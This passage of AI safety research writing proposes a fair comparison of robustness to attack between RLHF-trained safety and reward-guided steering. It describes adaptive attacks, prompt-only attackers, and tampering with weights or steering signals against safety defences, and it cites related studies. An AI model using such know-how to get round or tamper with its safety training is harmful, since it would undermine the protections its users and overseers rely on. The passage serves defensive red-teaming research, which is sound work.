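Nobody appears to have trained the same safety objective into a model's weights and into a steering signal, and then attacked both. Chittepu and colleagues compared safety-constrained RLHF with reward-guided methods, but they measured helpfulness and harmlessness, not resistance to tampering. *BarrierSteer* (2026) comes closer because it tests both a steering defence and methods that need training, including representation rerouting, against fixed attacks and attacks that adapt to the defence. But each method has its own training objective, so a difference in the results could come from the objective rather than from where the safety is stored.

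A fair test would start with one base model and one reward model. Researchers would use the reward model to train one copy of the base model with RLHF and to steer another copy during generation, adjusting the strength of each method until both copies refused equally often. They would then give each attacker the same access and budget against both systems, and measure how harmful the answers were and how much of its abilities each model kept.

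In theory, RLHF and reward-guided decoding aim for the same reward-tilted distribution, so they would be equally vulnerable to prompts if both reached it exactly. Any difference in this test against an attacker who can only send prompts would therefore come from how closely each method approximates that distribution. The reward model checks every new answer but can misjudge it, while the trained model has to generalise from the requests it saw in training. For the other attackers, the test would measure how much more work it takes to change the weights than to change the signal.
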